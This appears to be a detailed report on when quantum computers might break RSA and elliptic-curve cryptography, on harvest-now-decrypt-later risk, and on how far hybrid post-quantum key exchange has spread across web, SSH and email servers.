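Counts of logical qubits are also hard to compare, because laboratories use the term for units of very different quality. The neutral-atom company Infleqtion has reached 12 logical qubits with error detection and correction for lost atoms, according to Quantum Computing Report. A machine that only detects an error has to discard the attempt and start again. That works for a short demonstration, but a calculation with 70 million demanding steps would never finish. Infleqtion aims for a fault-tolerant system with more than 1,000 logical qubits by 2030, close to the number in Google's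 circuit. To get there, it needs more than eighty times as many logical qubits as it has now, and each must be far more reliable.

Willow is far less reliable than a machine that could break RSA-2048 would need to be. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher behind the 2025 estimate for RSA-2048, wrote in the comments on Aaronson's December post that Willow's logical qubits failed about once in a thousand rounds of error checks. According to the September architecture paper, RSA-2048 requires an error rate below one in ten trillion. Larger grids of physical qubits would help close this gap, because errors fall exponentially as the grid grows. On Willow, each step up in grid size cut the error rate roughly in half, and with more accurate physical qubits each step would cut it further.

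Companies write their roadmaps partly for investors. Aaronson distinguishes companies trying to solve the real technical problems from those organised around stock-market listings and high valuations, and sees almost no overlap between the two groups. He wrote that the experiments of 2025 had met or exceeded his expectations, with several kinds of hardware performing two-qubit operations at better than 99.9% accuracy. These results made him take more seriously what Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum say they could achieve by 2028 or 2029. He still said he did not know how many years such a machine would take to build, or which hardware would win.

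### Dates, and the people behind them

On 25 March 2026, less than a week before its paper appeared, Google set itself a deadline of 2029 for moving to post-quantum cryptography (SiliconANGLE, *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026). Google's announcement, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, cites progress in hardware, error correction and resource estimates but gives no date for a CRQC. Many people nevertheless took the deadline as a forecast of Q-Day.

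A migration target has to fall before the danger becomes unacceptable, which may be long before the machine is likely. A company that saw a one-in-ten chance of a CRQC by 2030 could sensibly aim to finish migrating in 2029, even though it expected the machine to arrive later. Cloudflare infers from Google's deadline and its new priority for authentication that Google is worried about Q-Day as soon as 2030. That may be right, but Google has not said so. *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026) points out that Google also has a separate goal, set in 2021, of building a useful error-corrected quantum computer by 2029. Such a machine could be useful for chemistry or physics but too small to break a key.

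The earliest date given for an actual attack is 2029. Cloudflare reports that the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, IBM's post-quantum security business, cannot rule out "moonshot attacks" on high-value targets as early as that year. The report is second-hand, and "cannot rule out" could mean a very small probability.

Aaronson's statements that spring show how easily such remarks become stronger when others repeat them. When asked whether quantum computers would break the internet's cryptography by 2030, he replied on 7 April, in the comments under *Before we start on quantum*, "I don't know and neither does anyone else." Later that month, he reported in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible" by around 2029. The summary at the head of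 Ivezic (2026), *Aaronson Warns*, made the stronger claim that hardware experts "now expect" one by then. Aaronson had also told Semafor, in *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*, that finishing the migration by 2029 would be wise because such machines could plausibly arrive by that year.

Qian Xu, a co-author of the Oratomic paper, said a machine like the one it describes could be running by the end of the decade, CyberScoop reported. In May, Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, published a model with a central date of 2033 and alternatives of 2030 and 2042. Both have a commercial interest in an early date. *Quantum Horizon* treats even 2035 as optimistic. According to Ivezic, Germany's cybersecurity agency expects a CRQC within 15 years, or possibly ten if qLDPC codes keep improving.

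The most systematic forecast comes from the Global Risk Institute, for which Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 key within 24 hours. Their answers averaged a 28% to 49% chance within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, so the low and high figures are the averages of the bottoms and tops of the ranges they chose. The ten-year result in the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* had been 19% to 34%.

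The 26 respondents disagreed widely. Thirteen put the ten-year chance at about half or higher, including six who put it above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less. The rise since the previous survey is also less reliable than it looks, as Ivezic explains in his review. The number of respondents dropped from 32 to 26, and the middle range on the questionnaire runs from 30% to 70%, so two or three people choosing a different box can move the average noticeably. Mosca and Piani note that their surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later ones did.

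The survey also closed before the Google and Oratomic papers appeared, and it asked only about RSA-2048. Shaw's *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, a summary of a report for the analyst firm GQI, argues that recent work exposes ECC-256 much earlier, which makes RSA-2048 a misleading yardstick. Repeating the survey with a question about elliptic curves would probably produce higher numbers, but it is unclear how much higher, since some respondents may have already expected resource estimates to keep falling.

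### The case for doubt

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, has long been sceptical of timelines for quantum computing. In *Quantum Computing Skeptics*, Schneier (2024) wrote that nobody knows whether money and effort can produce a useful machine, as they did a moon landing, or whether the task is as hard as landing a person on the sun. In *Google Wants to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography by 2029*, Schneier (2026) nevertheless supported Google's 2029 deadline. He did not expect a useful quantum computer "anywhere near that year", but he thought organisations would benefit in any case from being able to replace their algorithms quickly.

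Matthew Green went further and wrote that he would bet "huge amounts of money" against a relevant machine by 2029 or even 2035, though he admitted he might come to regret the prediction. He points to a shortage of profitable uses, but that would not necessarily stop the work, because governments might pay for codebreaking alone.

The most popular objection is based on factoring records. Recht (2026) wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* on 1 December that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer, and that the world still uses RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery. By this argument, after so little progress in three decades, a leap to numbers more than 600 digits long within a few years seems absurd.

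The largest number a quantum computer has factored is a poor measure of progress until error correction works. Factoring 15 takes so few operations that noisy qubits can sometimes finish without an error, especially if the programmers simplify the circuit for that number in advance. With an average of one error per thousand operations, a run of 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of containing no error, but a run of 10,000 succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. Qubits can therefore become several times more accurate without anyone factoring a noticeably larger number. Once error correction suppresses errors faster than they accumulate, the same kind of machine can run for far longer, and the limit becomes how many logical qubits it has.

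Aaronson compares the objection to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. A technology that works only past a certain threshold may show little visible progress before then, so the lack of it is weak evidence of failure. But the comparison doesn't show that success is near. Fusion power also has a threshold, and it has missed many predicted dates.

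A better milestone is a fully error-corrected run of Shor's algorithm, even if it only factors 15. In *Quantum Investment Bros*, Aaronson called this a real possibility before the 2028 US presidential election and judged it only a few steps beyond what Google, Quantinuum and QuEra had shown. He expects "smooth sailing" to larger numbers after that, but does not claim to know how fast progress would be. Infleqtion has run a simplified version of the algorithm on logical qubits, which is progress toward the milestone but still well short of it.

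The sceptics have a stronger argument in the engineering problems than in factoring records. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who took part in the Global Risk Institute's survey, says that light-based machines lose photons, superconducting ones need good connections between chips, and neutral atoms are slow. He regards these as mainly engineering limits and thinks RSA will probably be broken within 15 to 20 years. Although he believes in the technology, his estimate is much later than 2029.

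Gidney also raised the problem that ordinary noise can hide rarer faults. Google had tested a simpler error-correcting code, which guards against only one kind of error, and could not get its failure rate below about one in a million. The team attributed this floor to rare high-energy events such as cosmic rays, and a change to the chip's design lowered it to about one in ten billion. The full surface code was failing once in a thousand rounds, so tests of it would not have revealed even the original floor. Other rare faults could still be hidden in the same way, so the absence of surprises in current experiments is only mildly reassuring.

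Despite this, Gidney thought it more than 90% likely that at least one group would reach about one error per trillion basic logical operations before 2030. He is well placed to judge, though he works for one of the competitors. His forecast is about the reliability of logical qubits, not their number, so it could come true years before Q-Day.

A few critics believe that large quantum computers are impossible in principle. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that noise will always defeat error correction at scale. Others have suspected that the energy required would grow exponentially with the size of the problem, an objection the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein rejects on the cr.yp.to blog (2025). Experiments cannot yet exclude every such obstacle, but they have produced no evidence for one. Aaronson noted in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a reply to another critic, that even this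 critic did not suggest that anything learned so far rules out a scalable error-corrected machine.

Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, thinks that defenders can act without settling when a CRQC will exist. He admits that he doesn't understand the physics in the two papers. He asks whether a non-specialist can be more than 99% sure that no CRQC will exist in 2030, given what some specialists are saying. Cryptographers normally demand far better odds than 99%. A reviewer once objected to one of his designs because an attacker would have had a 1 in 537 million chance of success after an enormous amount of computing.

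## Data recorded today and read later

An attacker who plans to decrypt data after Q-Day can start recording it long before then, without knowing when Q-Day will come. The harm depends on how long the data stays sensitive and how many recorded connections the first machines could decrypt.

### How the attack works

If a hospital sends a patient's record to a specialist over an ordinary TLS connection, an attacker who wants to copy the traffic first needs access to it. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) lists three ways to get it, which are intercepting the network, manipulating internet routes to divert traffic, and gaining direct access to communications equipment. None of them requires breaking encryption. A passive tap on a fibre-optic cable leaves no trace for the hospital to find, according to Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) in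 *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*.

The attacker stores the encrypted record together with the handshake, the opening messages in which the two computers exchange their public values. A TLS 1.3 handshake is only about 2,160 bytes, but the attacker has to keep it exactly as sent. Both computers mix a fingerprint of these messages into their keys, so a copy with a missing byte would produce the wrong keys.

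The attacker then waits for a CRQC, which can recover the shared secret from the recorded public values. With that secret, the attacker can use an ordinary computer to derive the same symmetric keys that the hospital's computer derived and decrypt the record.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues at Carlos III University of Madrid tested every step of the attack except the quantum calculation. They recorded their own test connections and modified the software to reveal the secret that a CRQC would have calculated. The recording and that secret were enough to decrypt the data. This worked for two versions of TLS, for QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, and for SSH, which administrators use to control servers.

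Switching to post-quantum key exchange the next day would not protect the record that the attacker has already copied. An organisation can sometimes make the copied data worthless by replacing the information in it. Cloudflare advises organisations that finish migrating to change any passwords and access tokens that passed through the old systems. A bank can likewise issue a new card number, but a hospital cannot replace a patient's diagnosis.

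Data that never depended on public-key cryptography is much safer. *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), a post on Deeplinks, the blog of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the example of a phone's encrypted storage, which relies on a symmetric cipher. Messages the phone sent before its messaging app moved to post-quantum encryption are exposed if someone recorded them.

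### What forward secrecy can and cannot do

In an older mode of TLS 1.2, the browser picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone who obtains the matching private key can decrypt every recorded connection that used it. TLS 1.3 dropped this mode and normally uses fresh secrets for each connection, which gives it forward secrecy.

Forward secrecy was designed to protect against stolen keys, but a CRQC would get around it by recomputing the deleted secrets. The attacker would have to repeat the calculation for each connection they wanted to read, whereas with the older RSA mode, one calculation could open an entire archive of a server's traffic.

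Some connections get less protection than this. A browser returning to a website can encrypt its first data with a key left over from the previous visit, a shortcut called 0-RTT, and an attacker who breaks the earlier key exchange can read that data too. A long TLS 1.3 connection can change its keys, but it computes each new key from the last, so an attacker who breaks the initial key exchange can read the whole connection. Blanco-Romero and colleagues recommend switching off both the RSA mode and 0-RTT. The first change does not reduce performance, and the second adds one round trip when a visitor returns.

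SSH does better, because it can run a completely new key exchange in the middle of a connection. With the most frequent rekeying that Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested, a 5-megabyte transfer used 37 key exchanges, and an attacker would have to break every one to read it all. An attacker who wanted only a password from the first few kilobytes would still need to break just one. Draft extensions would bring the same feature to TLS and QUIC.

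Encrypted email is more vulnerable because senders normally encrypt to the recipient's long-term key, so breaking that one key could expose years of someone's mail. Aumasson (2026), in slides for the Black Hat security conference, lists the email standards PGP and S/MIME among the systems exposed to attackers who record data now and decrypt it later.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the Global Risk Institute's surveys, devised a simple test for whether an organisation is already too late. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the organisation needs to migrate, and z the number of years until Q-Day. If

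x + y > z,

some data will be exposed. The organisation sends its last data under the old encryption y years from now, and that data has to stay secret for x years after that. If Q-Day comes sooner, an attacker with a copy can read the data while it is still sensitive.

The table applies the test from the end of 2026, assuming a four-year migration and Q-Day at the end of either 2030 or 2035. A four-year migration would end at the deadline for US federal agencies, which must move key exchange on their most important systems by 31 December 2030, according to The Hacker News. The first two secrecy periods come from Blanco-Romero and colleagues. The three-year period for a card payment is an assumption about how long the card number remains valid.

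| Data | Must stay secret (x) | x + y | Q-Day in 2030 (z = 4) | Q-Day in 2035 (z = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | 25 to 50 years | 29 to 54 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Diplomatic cable | More than 25 years | More than 29 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Card payment | 3 years | 7 | Exposed | Safe |

Only the card payment changes from safe to exposed when Q-Day moves from 2035 to the end of 2030. A card used today will have expired before either date, but payments made from 2028 onwards would be exposed if Q-Day comes at the end of 2030. With Q-Day in 2035, the last payments under the old encryption would date from 2030, and those cards would have expired by 2033. That margin disappears if the migration takes more than six years instead of four. Financial records kept for audits must stay confidential for more than seven years, so they would be exposed in both cases.

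An earlier Q-Day would lengthen the exposure of the medical record and the cable. A record sent at the end of 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years would be readable for the last 21 of those years if Q-Day came in 2030, and for the last 16 if it came in 2035. An earlier Q-Day would also expose more old records. A machine in 2030 could read records sent from 2006 to 2010 before their 25 years were up, but by the end of 2035 they will no longer need to be secret.

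*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) expresses the same idea as a deadline for each item, which is Q-Day minus the number of years the item must stay secret. For the 25-year record, that deadline was 2005 or 2010. Both dates passed long before NIST had finished any post-quantum standard and before the Google and Oratomic papers appeared.

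A hospital that fails the test still has reason to hurry, because each year of delay adds another year of exposed records. The inequality shows whether any data will be exposed, but not how much. If the hospital finished its migration tomorrow, y would be zero and it would still fail the test, since 25 is more than nine, but only the records it had already sent would be exposed.

The diplomatic cable example does not apply if a foreign ministry encrypts its cables with symmetric keys that couriers deliver by hand, because there is no public-key exchange for a CRQC to break. The test also assumes that someone has recorded the data and would devote a quantum computer's time to decrypting it.

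### Is anyone recording?

On 2 December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt once they can, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Earlier official wording was more cautious. In 2023 the NSA and two other US agencies warned that attackers "could target" sensitive information now and use quantum computers on it later, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarised a June 2026 executive order as warning that foreign actors "may already be collecting" such data.

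*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's December passage at length. The passage names no adversary, incident or document. The agency is well placed to know, because it intercepts communications itself and may have secret intelligence about others who do. But it also wrote the statement to persuade the operators of national security systems to hurry. Outsiders cannot tell whether the firmer wording reflects new evidence or a greater sense of urgency.

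There is better public evidence that states intercept traffic on a large scale. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite two reports on American programmes: a presidential review from 2013, published after Edward Snowden's leaks, and a 2023 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog. These are evidence of the first step of the attack, collecting traffic, but not of storing encrypted traffic for a future quantum computer to decrypt.

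Blanco-Romero and colleagues rely on warnings from government agencies for that further claim. They call the attack "not a speculative risk", but write only that adversaries "may" be stockpiling data. Papers that cite the agencies this way add no independent evidence, however many there are.

Some states probably keep selected encrypted traffic. This is a reasonable inference, because several states can intercept traffic, storage is cheap and some secrets stay valuable for decades. Even without a quantum computer, an intelligence service might later read the messages by stealing a key or finding a flaw in the software. The lack of a public incident is weak evidence against such collection, because a tap can leave no trace. The public evidence does not show how much traffic these states keep or whose it is.

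The December statement also raised the possibility that recorded data could be read before Q-Day. The NSA issued it after AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) described the danger as adversaries storing data until AI breakthroughs mature. Filippo Valsorda, also quoted by Tsai, inferred that the companies had found an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because nobody had announced comparable progress in quantum hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. If Valsorda is right, however, someone who holds recorded data might be able to read some of it without a quantum computer.

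### The cost of keeping an archive

Nobody can record everything, so sceptics sometimes call the threat exaggerated. Blanco-Romero and colleagues calculated the cost of storage at commercial cloud prices of about $12 per terabyte per year. Encrypted data looks random, so an attacker cannot save space by compressing it.

| Share of the world's internet traffic | Volume added each year | Cost of storing it for a year |
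|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million terabytes | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | 880 million terabytes | $11 billion |
| 100% | 8.8 billion terabytes | $107 billion |

The cost of storage rises as the archive grows. Storing 1% of traffic for ten years would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion in total. A state with its own tape library would pay less, because tape has a one-time cost of about $5 per terabyte and can last more than 50 years. Blanco-Romero and colleagues leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which varies greatly, and interception may well be harder than storage. Some governments pass the cost of interception on to others, as Russia does to internet providers under its Yarovaya laws.

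Full capture would cost too much to be plausible for almost any state, but an attacker doesn't need even 1% of the world's traffic. In the Madrid group's model, a typical connection carries about two megabytes, so storing a million connections at the same cloud price would cost about $24 a year. Storage costs would therefore not stop an attacker with access to the right cable from recording the traffic of chosen targets.

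Choosing what to keep is fairly easy too. A TLS connection normally reveals the website's name and the server's address, so a collector can keep the traffic of a health service or a ministry and discard the rest. A newer feature called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, which makes the site harder to identify if many sites share the same address. The collector then has to guess from the timing and size of the messages, and will keep some useless traffic and miss some that matters.

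Collectors can also see which kind of key exchange a connection uses. As more of the internet moves to post-quantum key exchange, they can discard the connections that use it and concentrate on the rest, so organisations that migrate late may attract a growing share of their attention. But collectors cannot read the encrypted contents when they choose what to keep. They can identify an embassy's traffic without knowing which of ten thousand connections carried the important cable.

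Another objection, that most data loses its value quickly, holds for most web traffic. The token that keeps someone logged in to a website may expire within hours, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues accept that such data can wait for the migration. Old government traffic can keep its value longer, because a large collection may reveal more than any single message. CyberScoop quoted a speaker who worried that an adversary could read 10 or 20 years of a country's history and deduce its plans. On this view, the data still at risk are health and genetic records, state secrets, the identities of informants, and passwords that nobody has changed.

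### How many connections could the first machines read?

The number of keys a CRQC can break limits the attack more than storage does. The table shows how many keys a machine running without interruption could break per year, based on the running times estimated by Cain and colleagues and by Google.

| Machine | Time per key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oratomic's fastest design for ECC-256 | About 10 days | About 36 |
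| Oratomic's fastest design for RSA-2048 | About 97 days | Fewer than 4 |
| Google's design for ECC-256 | 18 to 23 minutes | About 23,000 to 29,000 |

Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that the world's computers open roughly ten trillion connections a day. Oratomic's machine could break only 36 keys a year, or one every ten days, so its owner could not search an archive by decrypting everything in it. They would have to know beforehand which recordings to decrypt. An ordinary patient's record and most business traffic would be safe from such a machine.

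The best targets would be keys that each decrypt a lot of recorded data. Breaking one RSA key might take 97 days, but it would decrypt every recorded connection made with that key in the older TLS mode. The long-term key for a senior official's email could also be worth the wait. Forward secrecy protects much better against a slow machine than against a fast one. At ten days per key, reading the whole 5-megabyte SSH transfer, with its 37 key exchanges, would take just over a year.

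The owner of a fast-clock machine would no longer need to know which connection held a secret. They could break more than 20,000 keys a year, enough to work through the recorded traffic of one embassy or company and open connections on the chance that they contained something useful. Even so, the owner would be able to read fewer than one in a hundred billion of the connections made in a year. The people at risk would be those whose traffic an attacker had a reason to keep, and anyone whose data passed through the same systems.

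These limits apply to the first machines, but an attacker can store recorded data until better ones exist. The tenfold speed-up that Cain and colleagues consider possible would let their design break about one key a day. A state could also build several machines. If a medical record must stay secret for 50 years, its encryption has to withstand every quantum computer built until the 2070s. The slowness of the first CRQC therefore most protects data that will lose its value within a few years of Q-Day.

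The owner of a CRQC would also have to choose between reading old traffic and forging signatures. Cloudflare expects the owner of a slow, expensive machine to attack long-lived keys that give lasting access, such as those that sign software. If breaking each key took only minutes, an attacker might prefer to only read traffic, because reading can stay secret. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares this to the breaking of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The Allies could keep reading German messages only while Germany trusted Enigma.

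An attacker can decrypt an archive on its own premises, whereas a forged signature has to reach a victim, who may notice it. A single confirmed forgery could push the whole world into replacing its keys. Secret decryption suits an intelligence service better than a criminal, who usually has to use stolen access to make money from it. A state that built the first CRQC would therefore have good reason to hide it, and organisations waiting for public news of Q-Day could, for years afterwards, go on sending data that the state could read.

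## Quantum-safe key exchange and how far it has spread

Once a browser and a server switch to a post-quantum key exchange, recordings of their later connections should be useless to the owner of a CRQC. Use on the web has grown quickly, from under 3% of the requests people sent to Cloudflare's network at the start of 2024 to about 71% by August 2026. The usual method is a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs an old and a new algorithm together so that an attacker has to break both.

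### How the two algorithms work together

X25519 is the older elliptic-curve exchange, and ML-KEM-768 is the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define the combination in a standard that came out in August 2026. A patient's browser and a hospital's server would use it like this:

1. The browser creates a fresh key pair for each algorithm and puts both public keys in its first message. The ML-KEM key takes up 1,184 bytes and the X25519 key 32.
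2. The server uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a fresh random secret. It also picks an X25519 secret number of its own and combines it with the browser's X25519 key. It now holds two shared secrets of 32 bytes each.
3. The server replies with the encrypted ML-KEM secret, which takes up 1,088 bytes, and its own 32-byte X25519 key.
4. The browser decrypts the ML-KEM secret and combines the server's X25519 key with its own secret number. It now holds the same two secrets.

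Both sides then join the secrets end to end:

shared secret = ML-KEM secret ∥ X25519 secret (32 + 32 = 64 bytes)

TLS 1.3 uses a function called HKDF to turn the result of the key exchange into the connection's keys. The hybrid feeds HKDF 64 bytes instead of 32 and leaves the rest of the protocol unchanged. The ML-KEM secret goes first because US federal rules require the first secret to come from an approved method, and X25519 is not approved.

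An attacker with a CRQC could calculate the X25519 secret from a recording but would still lack the 32-byte ML-KEM secret, which has 2^256 possible values. An attacker who found a flaw in ML-KEM but had no CRQC would lack the X25519 secret. In both cases, the keys the mixing function produces should look random. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron cite a proof of this in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*. The proof assumes that the function's output stays unpredictable when the attacker knows either half of the input, and that each half has a fixed length.

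An early trial shows why engineers wanted to keep the old algorithm alongside the new one. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested two hybrids, one of which used a new algorithm called SIKE. Researchers broke SIKE three years later (Ristic, 2026, *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*). That break alone did not expose the trial's connections, because they also used an elliptic-curve key exchange.

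The X25519 half does not protect against an attacker who has a CRQC, so after Q-Day the protection depends on ML-KEM alone. Both halves also take their random numbers from the same computer, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if its generator is weak, a leak through one algorithm can undermine the other.

### Larger first messages

The hybrid's messages are 38 times as large as the old ones on the browser's side and 35 times as large on the server's.

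| Key exchange | Browser sends | Server sends | Joined secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | 64 bytes |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,249 bytes | 1,153 bytes | 64 bytes |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes | 80 bytes |

The last two use NIST's own curves, P-256 and P-384, and suit organisations that need an approved algorithm for both halves.

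An extra kilobyte is small compared with a web page, but it makes the first message too large for one network packet. A packet usually holds about 1,500 bytes, and the message has to carry the site's name and various settings as well as the new keys. TLS allows a message to span several packets, but some older servers and firewalls accept the first one only in a single piece, so the connection fails when it is split.

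Cloudflare ran into this problem on the links from its network to its customers' servers. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports that about 0.34% of the servers Cloudflare scanned could not complete a connection that opened with a post-quantum key. Cloudflare connects to millions of servers, so switching them all at once would have cut off thousands.

For years it therefore opened these connections with an X25519 key and listed the hybrid only as an option. A server that preferred the hybrid had to ask it to restart the handshake, which added a round trip. Thousands of other servers supported the hybrid but accepted the X25519 key, so a future CRQC could decrypt recordings of those connections.

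In September 2026 Cloudflare began testing each server daily, one algorithm at a time, and opening connections with the hybrid wherever it works. Among the first million or so domains, about 33% moved to the hybrid and 64% stayed on X25519. The share of connections that had to start over fell from about 52% to 3.7%. Post-quantum connections to the scanned servers rose from roughly 25 billion to 45 billion a day, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the new system.

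The hybrid seems to have little effect on speed. Google reported in 2024 that it lengthened the opening exchange in desktop Chrome by 4% at the median. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful delay, but its measurements were made from cloud data centres with fast connections, so the delay may be larger on a phone with a poor signal.

### How much web traffic uses it

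Cloudflare's figures are the best known because the company publishes them continuously. They separately cover visitors' requests to Cloudflare and the servers that its customers run behind it.

| Date | Human requests using a post-quantum exchange | Customers' servers supporting one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.5% |
| Start of 2024 | Under 3% | – |
| Start of 2025 | 29% | Under 1% |
| Late October 2025 | Over 50% | – |
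| February 2026 | Over 60% | About 10% |
| 7 April 2026 | Over 65% | – |
| 17 August 2026 | About 71% | About 11% |
| September 2026 | – | 12.8% |

Most of the earlier entries come from Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) and *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported the 29% figure, and Ristic took the August figures from Cloudflare's dashboard.

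The share of human requests using quantum-safe key exchange grew by about two percentage points a month both in 2025 and between February and August 2026. The Google and Oratomic papers appeared during the second period and made no visible difference to the growth. That is not surprising if heise online's *Cloudflare Report* is right to attribute the growth to browser updates, which were under way long before the papers.

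The 71% is a share of web requests to Cloudflare, not of the whole internet. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* counts requests, so someone who browses all day weighs more than someone who checks one page. Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of all websites, according to Westerbaan (2026) in *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet*. Since October 2022, it has offered a post-quantum exchange on all of those sites that use TLS 1.3. Many other hosts have not, so the share for the web as a whole is probably lower.

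The figure also leaves out automated traffic, such as one company's computers sending records to another's. The 29% of human requests that don't use quantum-safe key exchange must come mostly from limits on the visitors' side, because Cloudflare's side is ready. To use it, visitors need Chrome or Edge 131 or later, or Firefox 132 or later. Those versions all date from late 2024. Someone with an old phone that no longer gets updates still uses the old exchange and probably doesn't know it.

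The largest omission is the connection between Cloudflare and its customers' servers. Cloudflare can deliver public pages such as news articles from its own copies, but it has to fetch a patient's test results from the hospital's server over a second connection. The record then crosses two links, and an attacker needs to record only one of them. Only 12.8% of customers' servers supported the hybrid in September 2026. Even that figure may be too high, because Cloudflare's scanner tests only servers that use TLS 1.3 and counts a server as ready whether or not it chooses the hybrid in practice. But servers carry very different amounts of traffic, so the share of data the hybrid protects on this second link could be much higher or lower.

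### What independent scans found

Researchers outside Cloudflare have also scanned the web, and at first sight their results differ widely. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the top million domains from 11 places around the world and found the hybrid on 31% in July 2025 and nearly half in March 2026. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) puts the share at 49.3%. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, by Loizou and Ghadafi (2026), reports the hybrid on 44.0% of the 4,063 British organisations' websites that could be reached on 30 June 2026. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, by Haque, Vinberg and colleagues at the security company Bitsight (2026), reports it on only 9.1% of 8,960 web servers.

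The difference comes mostly from how the researchers chose their targets. The first three teams connected to websites by name, as a browser does, and often reached a network like Cloudflare's that stands in front of the site. Haque and colleagues connected to IP addresses, and a shared server often can't answer properly without the site's name. Of the 11,979 Cloudflare domains they tried by name, 9,297 used the hybrid. Of the 11,048 Cloudflare addresses they tried without naming a site, only 437 did, and most of the others did not complete a TLS 1.3 connection.

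About half of popular websites offered hybrid key exchange by the middle of 2026. Among servers that organisations run themselves, the share was probably nearer one in ten, close to Cloudflare's own count. In the Bitsight sample, healthcare, legal and utility organisations had almost no support for it, though medical records are among the data that must stay secret longest.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute nearly 70% of the deployment they saw to Cloudflare and Fastly, two companies that deliver websites for their owners. Only about 15% of the million domains therefore got the hybrid any other way. In Britain, Loizou and Ghadafi could predict whether a site supported it much better from its hosting provider than from its line of business, so a law firm, for example, may have the hybrid on its website without ever having decided to adopt it.

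### Beyond the web

An attacker might record more than web traffic. The Bitsight team also scanned other services by address, and the results vary widely.

| Service | Protocol | Servers supporting a post-quantum exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' access to servers | SSH | 45.2% |
| Websites | HTTPS | 9.1% |
| Staff directories | LDAPS | 7.4% |
| Reading email | IMAP and POP3 over TLS | 0.6% and 0.5% |
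| Sending email from a mail program | SMTPS | 0.5% |
| Windows remote desktop | RDP | 1 server of 8,602 |

SSH is far ahead because OpenSSH, the most common program for it, introduced a hybrid key exchange in 2022 and turned it on by default, so administrators got it with routine updates. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, examined 1.52 million servers on 16 February 2026. About 23% of organisations supported a post-quantum exchange on practically every SSH server they had, and 60% supported it on none. The administrator's computer must also support the exchange, so the share of protected connections may be lower than the share of ready servers.

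Most of these servers use sntrup761, which OpenSSH chose before NIST had finished its standards. Only about 6% offered ML-KEM with X25519. *Post-Quantum/Traditional Hybrid Key Exchange with the Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* (Kampanakis, Stebila and Hansen, 2026), published in August 2026, specifies how to use ML-KEM in SSH. An organisation that has to use NIST's algorithms may therefore need to change its SSH servers a second time, to ML-KEM, although sntrup761 already protects recorded traffic from later decryption by a quantum computer.

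Email lags badly. Loizou and Ghadafi tested the servers that receive mail for British organisations and found support for quantum-safe key exchange at 6.4% of the 3,858 they could reach. Only 144 organisations supported it for both their website and their mail. A hospital could therefore protect its patient portal and still send a referral letter over a connection that a CRQC could later decrypt.

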